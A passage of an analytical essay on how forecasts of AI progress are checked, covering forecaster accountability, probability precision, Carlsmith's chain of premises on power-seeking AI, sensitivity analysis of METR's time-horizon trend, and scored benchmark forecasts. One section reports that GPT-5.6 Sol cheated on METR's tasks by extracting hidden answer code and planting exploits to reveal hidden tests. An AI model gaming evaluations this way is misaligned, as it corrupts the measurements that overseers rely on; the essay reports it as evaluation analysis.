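People can judge a forecaster's method when she publishes a model and her results when she enters a tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared these two kinds of accountability by randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for how they reasoned, for how accurate they were, for both, or for neither.

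Forecasters who were held accountable for their results, their reasoning, or both did better than those who weren't held accountable. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for reasoning, and the gap grew over ten months. But forecasters accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, which made the people who read it more accurate. Accountability for both produced better forecasts than accountability for reasoning alone, and better knowledge sharing than accountability for results alone.

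Long-range forecasters can so far be held accountable only for their reasoning. If the experiment's results apply to long-range forecasts, publishing a model may improve its author's accuracy less than a scored record would, but improve other forecasters' accuracy more. However, readers in the experiment were working on the same questions and could learn from the outcomes, while readers of a long-range AI forecast cannot yet use outcomes to check its reasoning.

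### Reading the reasons

Good and bad forecasters explain their forecasts differently. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse explanations from several tournaments, written by people ranging from casual online workers to superforecasters, in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* The best forecasters more often compared the event with similar ones, weighed conflicting views and tried to combine them. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like those of superforecasters.

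This doesn't show that writing such explanations makes forecasters more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people in the same tournament, found that the accurate ones tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Such people may simply write better explanations. If a forecast of AI progress discusses several opposing arguments, readers have some reason to trust its author more. But anyone can copy the style, and the evidence comes from short notes on questions that resolved quickly.

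None of these studies tested whether forecasters score better when they publish a sensitivity analysis showing how their answers change with their assumptions. The training trials don't isolate the effect of writing either, because the project encouraged the untrained group to explain their forecasts too. In the fourth year, the trained and untrained groups each wrote more than 6,600 explanations.

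### How many digits carry information

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournament became consistently less accurate when rounded into a few broad bands. The bands matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on the shortest questions. This is evidence against the common objection to numerical forecasts that 37% is no better than "unlikely".

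Broad bands worsen the expected Brier score because, by the formula given earlier, stating a probability *d* away from a well-calibrated belief adds *d*² to it. The analysts' scale uses "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%. If someone believes 79% and says "likely", a reader who assumes the middle of the band, 67.5%, adds about 0.013 to the expected score. By comparison, rounding 37.4% to 37% adds 0.000016.

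The gain from extra precision also depends on the forecaster's skill. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters, who had strong track records, became less accurate when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest five percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy even when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest twenty.

The next table gives the number of resolved questions it would take to show that a forecaster's exact probabilities are more accurate than the same probabilities rounded. It assumes she is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, with probabilities near 50%. The threshold is a difference in accuracy of at least twice its standard error.

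| Difference between exact and rounded forecast | Added to the Brier score per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 40,000 |

A forecaster of AI progress with 50 resolved questions could not show that her probabilities are more accurate than ones 25 percentage points away. Her record therefore doesn't support finer distinctions, though they may still be meaningful.

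A program that runs 10,000 simulated histories and reports a 37.4% chance has a sampling error of about half a point. More runs would shrink that error without adding information about AI. By comparison, Halstead's own judgement moved the AI Futures Model's figure for January 2030 by ten points. The decimals can help a modeller see how much the output moves when she changes an input, but as a forecast, "about 35 to 40%" is just as informative.

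Rounding is riskier near zero. Rounding to the nearest ten points would turn the same model's forecast of below 4% for the 2026 speed-up into 0%, ruling out something that METR's estimate suggests happened. Small probabilities need finer steps, such as 1%, 2% and 5%, even when nobody can justify decimal places.

### Multiplying many premises

Some forecasters write out an argument as a series of premises, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises hold.

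| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
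| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product of the six probabilities is very sensitive to errors in the same direction. If every probability were ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the result would be 13%. If every one were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%. An outlook on AI that is slightly too gloomy or too hopeful could easily shift all six at once, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong give the same warning about multiplying quantities, since two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning.

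Yudkowsky argues that breaking a forecast into a long chain of stages tends to make the final probability too low, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky says people forget how much surviving the early stages should raise their confidence in the later ones, hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the earlier ones, which deals with part of the first problem, but it is easier to give a conditional probability than to fully imagine a world where the earlier premises have come true. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

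An estimate built from a chain of premises can also be too high, and the premises must still hold even if a forecaster doesn't write them down. An event that needs six things to happen is less likely than any one of them, and Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that people tend to overestimate the chance of several events all happening. A vivid story of AI takeover may therefore seem more probable than its steps allow. So we can't tell from the number of premises alone whether an estimate is too high or too low.

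A forecaster can check an estimate by grouping the premises differently. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises together imply a 26% chance that, once people have strong reasons to deploy such systems, building safe ones proves much harder than building unsafe ones and some of the systems then do great damage. Someone might accept each of his figures but put the combined claim at 40% when judging it directly. Her total would then be 8% instead of 5%, and she would have to decide which she believes. She could also check her estimate by breaking the opposite conclusion into steps, listing what would have to go right.

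Neither check can show which answer is correct, and no tournament has scored a chain of premises like this over fifty years. But critics could regroup the premises only because the forecaster had published them along with the 5% estimate.

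## What sensitivity analysis finds and what it misses

Adding ten percentage points to any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities raises his estimate from 5.1% to at most 6.4%. Adding ten points to all six raises it to 13%. Both are sensitivity analyses, but a reader who saw only the single changes would think the estimate much firmer than it is.

### Changing one input, or all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, keeping the others at the forecaster's central values, and records how the result changes. This is enough for a model that only adds its inputs together, because each input then has the same effect whatever the others are. In most other models, the effect of one input depends on the others, and the method can miss this completely.

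Suppose AI research moves at the speed of the slower of two activities, writing code and running experiments, and both start out equally fast. Doubling the speed of only one does not speed up research, because it still has to wait for the other. A table that changes one input at a time would therefore show no effect from either, even though doubling both doubles the speed of research. Statisticians call an effect that depends on the combination of inputs an interaction.

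Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, usually in thousands of random combinations, and divides the variance of the results among them. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Each input gets a share:

share of input *X* = variance of the average result at each value of *X* ÷ variance of all the results

In the example, suppose coding and experiments each have a speed of 1 or 2, with both speeds equally likely. Research moves at 1 in three of the four combinations and at 2 in the fourth, so its mean speed is 1.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The average research speed is 1 when coding is slow and 1.5 when it is fast. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, a third of the total. Experiments account for another third, and the interaction between the two accounts for the rest.

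The extrapolation of METR's time horizon has a milder version of this problem. With steady doubling, the horizon reaches a threshold of ten work-years 73 months after March 2025. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 work-months alone cuts 28 months from that wait, and making each doubling 10% shorter than the last alone cuts 36. Making both changes leaves a wait of 29 months, whereas subtracting both reductions would leave nine. If each change has even odds, the shorter doublings account for about 61% of the variance, the threshold for 29%, and their interaction for about a tenth.

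The statistician Andrea Saltelli has long argued against one-at-a-time testing. In 2010 he and Paola Annoni showed that with ten inputs, all the combinations it tries lie inside a ball that fills about 0.25% of the space of possible combinations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Ksenia Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines and found that 42% failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly, though the share varied by discipline. AI forecasters have less excuse than most for this, because a program that already draws thousands of random histories has produced most of what a global analysis needs.

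A global analysis still depends on the ranges the modeller chooses. An input with a single fixed value gets a share of zero, as α would in the AI 2027 model. The simple division into shares also assumes that inputs vary independently, but the AI Futures Model links some of its draws by design.

### Changing the data

Forecasts that extend a trend also depend on which observations go into it. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 AI models. The table shows how the doubling time of the 50% horizon depends on the trend's starting year. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach one work-month (167 hours) if the trend continued steadily from the 320-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

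| Start of trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One work-month reached (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the estimates from both other starting years. The interval reflects uncertainty about the tasks but not about whether the trend should start in 2023.

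Choosing the year requires a view about causes. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, says the recent pace suggests that AGI could be about three years away. But it expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizable part of their budgets. Someone who accepts that explanation has reason to use the older, slower trend for dates beyond 2027.

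The new tasks also changed the trend. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR changed the software that runs the tests at the same time, but a separate comparison showed that this made little difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

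Leave-one-out refitting tests the data more systematically. The analyst refits the trend once for each observation, leaving that observation out. The following table shows the results for the five models released in 2025 that METR measured on the new tasks, with a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons.

| Model left out | Release in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 118 days |
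| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 136 days |
| o3 | April | 109 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 120 days |
| GPT-5 | August | 122 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 98 days |

Leaving out a model near the middle of the trend line hardly changes its slope, but leaving out the earliest or latest model changes it a lot, because the points at the ends have the most influence. The newest model is always at one end, so each release has an unusually large effect on the trend just when people are most interested in it.

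Estimates of how much AI is speeding up research have a similar weakness. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress at 1.9-fold, compared with the company's published 1.7, because METR included results from unreleased models. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period, which would make the speed-up look larger.

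### METR's correction and its other choices

METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep success curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models, because the collection has few long tasks to constrain the fit at that length. When METR (2026) corrected the mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the pace since 2024.

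The correction led to a wider check of the method. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the strongest model on the measure and so the most sensitive to choices of method.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, corrected | 12 h |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
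| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Shared slope and adjusted human times | 7 h 51 min |
| Private tasks and adjusted human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model a better record on easy tasks oddly shortens its horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

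The table also shows an interaction between two changes. Sharing one slope alone cuts the horizon by about 30%, and adjusting the human times alone cuts it by 36%. Those separate effects would predict a horizon of a little over five hours with both changes, but the actual result is nearly eight. The adjustment barely affects the shared-slope method, because that method is less sensitive to errors in the times.

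The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding a handful of public machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the difference only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. This choice alone often makes its intervals run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and most of the alternative methods give estimates within those intervals.

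The estimates of how long tasks take people have large errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks probably take less time than METR estimates, which would make the best models' horizons too long.

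ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, studied the same problem and found an error in the other direction. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, and accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor does not change how fast they grow. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis. The analysis also did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the error grow with task length and change the doubling time too.

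This blog post calls the doubling time robust, and it is robust to errors in the human times, but not to everything else. Changing the tasks moved the trend since 2023 by a fifth, and changing the starting year moved it by more than half. In a January note on the measure's limits, published by METR (2026), a main author on the original paper wrote that many people overstate the measure's precision.

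### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

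| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 h | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or over a year of progress at the pace since 2024. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. If the attempt counts as a success, a model can get credit for finding a leaked answer, which is a different skill from the one the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors but removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

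The choice of scoring rule can affect a trend just as much. When GPT-5.6 Sol, dated to METR's report of 26 June, is added to the five models of 2025, the doubling time is 147 days if cheating counts as failure, 84 if METR discards it, and 64 or less if it counts as success. A trend fitted to more models would vary less. But a statistical interval around one scoring rule can be badly misleading. Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the upper end of the interval for the model's time horizon is 40 hours, far below the estimate under either alternative.

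METR instead relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion is sensible, but because it already relies on the trend, a forecaster cannot then use the model as new evidence that the trend has continued.

### Comparing whole models

All the tests so far assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Drew Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve whose shape is estimated from the data. To compare the two models, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the data, fitted both models to the rest, and scored their predictions for the hidden part with proper scoring rules. The flexible model predicted better overall.

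Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. GPT-4 started at under four minutes, so some of the apparent growth since 2023 in the trends above took place where task length is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

METR tested alternatives to its standard method by hiding whole families of similar tasks, so that a method could not score well just by having seen a near-copy. The version with one shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that this version beat METR's standard method on all but one of their 12 measures. Because the two groups used different tests, their agreement is a stronger reason to change the method than either result alone.

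*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another whole-model comparison, estimates that METR's horizons at 80% reliability are about ten times too high, whereas METR's own alternative curves mostly made them longer. The difference comes from letting tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Hard tasks then lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it, and no setting in the standard model can produce that effect. But a tenfold error shifts forecast dates by only 3.3 doublings, or ten months at the pace since 2024, and the post estimates that the correction moves timelines by no more than about a year.

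Its title refers to the problem titotal raised, that several growth curves fit the data about equally well. On its time horizons page, METR defends the exponential by reporting that in March 2025 it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. That result does not rule out other accelerating curves, such as titotal's gradual one. Hiding part of the data helps in choosing between models of today's tasks, but it helps much less in choosing between growth curves that differ mainly in future years.

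### Changing the question

Even the model that best fits METR's tasks may not measure what most people want to know. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. This suggests that agents reach a 50% success rate at under four hours of real research work, while METR's most cautious figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The gap is only approximate, because the two figures come from different tasks and both depend on estimates of human time. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear result that a computer can check.

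METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that require judgement, and its title describes AI abilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that in one task the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. No reanalysis of the earlier software tasks could have revealed these weaknesses, because those tasks didn't involve such judgement.

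Surveys provide the clearest evidence that forecasts depend on how the question is asked, since survey designers can vary it. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" means that the same is true of every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey's median dates of 2047 for the first milestone and 2116 for the second.

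That gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues point to slower adoption, but the questionnaire told people to consider only feasibility for both milestones. Some may have considered adoption anyway. The labour question also followed questions about particular occupations, including one the respondent expected to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that it may be partly an effect of wording.

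AI Impacts also asked about the same milestone in two ways. Some respondents gave the year by which its chance would reach a fixed probability, such as 50%. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Consistent beliefs would produce the same curve either way. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when the chance of machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years. Those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%.

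Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years within a single definition. That is about as large as the most widely reported change in these surveys, in which the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts kept its wording the same, so wording does not explain that change. But someone comparing two surveys that worded the question differently could easily mistake a framing effect for a change of opinion.

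Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both wordings to get 2047. Rerunning their calculation with other formulas for combining answers would test that step, just as METR's checks tested its curves, tasks and scoring rules. But if everyone had answered the same question, rerunning the calculation would not have revealed the effect of wording. AI Impacts found that effect by asking randomly chosen groups different questions. Similarly, changing the settings of one model cannot settle whether doubling times will shorten. Forecasters who disagree about this need rival models that make different predictions for the next year or two.

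## How published forecasts of AI capability have scored

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year or two, so they have the longest record. In most of them, AI scored higher than forecasters expected, often above the top of their stated ranges. Forecasts from simulation models have a shorter record and have missed in both directions. AI 2027 described faster progress than has occurred on most of the measures its authors later checked. Within three months, the same group's August 2026 simulations appeared to have forecast progress that was too slow.

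### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to forecast the best AI score on four benchmarks for each year up to 2025. Two of them are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in short videos and objects in images altered to fool it.

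Steinhardt scored the first year of forecasts in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The median forecast for the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 was 13%, and the actual best score was 50%. For MMLU, the forecast was 57% and the result was 68%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The video result fell inside its range, and progress on altered images was slower than forecast.

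If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But both misses came from progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than two. Google published Minerva, the system behind the MATH score, in the last days of June 2022, and with a deadline one week earlier, the MATH score would have been much lower. A year later, Steinhardt found that his own forecasts and those of Metaculus users, all made after the Minerva result, were well calibrated for 2023. Hypermind's forecasts, which dated from 2021, were again too low on MMLU.

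In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts on AI and other risks about AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their Brier scores on this question are 0.95 and 0.84. In a 2025 review of the tournament, the institute found that across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of about 10% to the actual outcomes, and the experts about 25%.

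The superforecasters usually start from past frequencies, which may have hurt their accuracy here because sudden jumps in AI ability had been rare. None of these forecasters published a model or a sensitivity analysis, so we cannot tell from their misses whether either would have revealed the problem.

### The institute's panel and Benjamin Todd's forecasts

The institute now runs a standing panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

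| Question, for the end of 2026 | Todd's forecast | Other panel members | Outcome so far, by Todd's figures | Inside Todd's range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 32% | Mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | No |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% | Well below his on average | 53% at the end of 2025 | No |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | Mostly about 3 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 | On track for 5–9 hours |

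Todd expected the top FrontierMath score to reach 97% in 2030, and it nearly did so more than three years early. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Revenue and the use of AI at work are inside his forecast ranges, bringing the total to three out of five forecasts. If those were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

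He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise by equal amounts each year, when early progress is closer to exponential. Suppose a score has gone from 5% to 10% in a year. Adding five points a year gives 20% after two more years, while doubling each year gives 40%.

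METR's tables had separated the two trends by starting year, so the assumption behind Todd's first error had been identified by January 2026. But the panel's medians were published without a statement of that assumption, and readers could not see how much the medians depended on it.

Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting progress slightly too soon. He says that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This is a rule of thumb rather than a score, since interview remarks seldom include a probability or an exact definition.

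The largest gap in Todd's comparison is in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated the proof, which could take several years, but he also points to hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October.

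A median alone does not show how badly the researchers did, because someone whose median is 2054 may have given 2026 a 1% chance or a 15% chance, and those forecasts would score very differently. Todd's own forecast is easier to grade. He gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would earn a Brier score of 0.86 if mathematicians accept the proof.

Cotra's forecast of the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 shows a different difficulty, because the question included no rule for scoring cheating. METR's three June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by how METR scored the model's cheating. The lowest was below Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, and the other two were well above it. If the forecast had come due then and been judged on that model's result, it would have been too high or too low depending on the scoring rule.

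A Redwood Research forecaster reported an error in one of his assumptions rather than in a predicted date. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be around 20, and he finds one well above 100 plausible. Because he had published the ratio, he could identify which number was wrong, and he revised his forecast for the rest of the year to reflect it.

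### Many misses on one trend

Forecasts that rest on the same trend tend to miss together, so a dozen that all came out too low are far from a dozen separate tests. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two forecasts, then *n* forecasts carry about as much information about average bias as this number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, ten forecasts count as 1.2 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.25. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many questions the organisers add. Adding questions on other subjects or waiting another year helps much more than adding benchmarks.

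Correlated results also make calibration hard to judge from a single year. A forecaster who gives five 80% ranges each year can be perfectly calibrated over decades and still miss all five in some years. This would happen in about one year out of 3,000 if the results were independent, but in one year out of five if the ranges always all hit or all miss together.

The record therefore amounts to perhaps three tests, covering 2021 to 2022, 2022 to 2025, and 2025 to 2026. Forecasts were too low in all three, which is better evidence of a habit of underestimating progress than any single year's results. Benchmark forecasts call for further caution because people tend to write questions about the benchmarks that AI companies are starting to work on. Some forecasters also learned from their mistakes. Todd reports that he had corrected both of his by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more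 accurate afterwards.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described events month by month, so it could be checked. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside check from autumn 2025, found that everything the scenario placed in August had essentially happened by the end of September, and put reality one month behind the scenario. Six months of real time had therefore covered about five months of the scenario, a pace of roughly 83%.

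*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantitative prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the AI 2027 scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The headline figure was 65% of the scenario's pace. Different ways of averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. Their preliminary figure was 75% by July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues gave 70–90% in August.

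In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. If the pace stays constant, dividing 33 months by it gives a new estimate of the time from publication to superintelligence.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | End of the story moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February 2026 | Early 2030 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February 2026 | Mid-2029 |
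| 75% | Preliminary figure, July 2026 | End of 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| 90% | Top of the August 2026 range | Spring 2028 |

The choice of average moves the date by about a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to decline, which would further slow progress until AI did more of the research. The August range isn't directly comparable with the February one, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

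The average combines measures that progressed at very different rates. By the February grading, the help that AI gives to research had reached only about 17% of what the story predicted, far behind benchmarks and data-centre construction. The authors later attributed part of this shortfall to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began. AI's help to research drives the scenario, and in November 2026 it became the one measure on which reality seemed to be ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's new estimate that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the story.

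Naam reaches the opposite conclusion with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI 2027 greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap grew from June to October. He could use little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. AI 2027 therefore overestimated the length of real tasks but slightly underestimated the speed of progress at one company, and a single pace figure cannot represent both results.

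Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It had an advantage over the panel because its authors already expected rapid progress. Most people guessed too low, so any forecaster who expected fast progress would have scored well.

### The moving automated-coder medians

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates for the automated coder later once and then earlier twice. In December 2025, the new model moved them several years later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved them about a year and a half earlier.

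| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None published |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None published |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Forecasters are not at fault for changing their minds, but if they use all the evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change. A few revisions in one direction are not enough to show that the authors were reacting too slowly, and they had revised in the other direction just before.

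They based the April change partly on METR's new task collection, which showed a faster trend that newly tested models continued. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lowering the horizon removes 1.6 doublings, which at a steady four months each accounts for about six months of the roughly eighteen-month shift.

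The doubling time was among the most influential inputs in December, and Kokotajlo's published sensitivity analysis had already shown how far his date moved when he changed it. When new data on the doubling time came in, an outsider could have predicted the direction and approximate size of the update. Nobody outside could have predicted the cut in the required horizon, which was a judgement about one model.

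In August the authors wrote that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR published its report less than three months later.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

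The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

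METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but, on METR's account, cannot explain why it has lasted.

Lifland and colleagues turned this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure:

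speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (overall speed-up − 1)

With an overall speed-up of 1.9 and a share of 80%, the result is 1.72. This matches Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 only by coincidence, because that figure describes the overall speed-up. The next table applies the formula to METR's other figures, with a second column for a share of one half, just below the majority that METR thought likely.

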